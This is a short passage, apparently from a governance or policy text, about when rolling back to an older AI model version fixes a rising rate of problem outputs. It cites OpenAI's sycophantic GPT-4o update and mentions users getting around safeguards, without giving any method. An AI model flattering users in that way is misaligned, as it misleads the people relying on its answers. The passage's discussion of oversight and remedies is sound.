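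Rollback is a quick remedy only if the older version still meets the limit. It should work when an update caused the problem, as with OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o. It may not work when the rate is rising because users have moved to riskier tasks or found new ways around the safeguards. A company can check this in advance by running the older version on a sample of current requests at every review. If the older version no longer meets the limit, the company should plan for a remedy that takes eight weeks rather than ten minutes.
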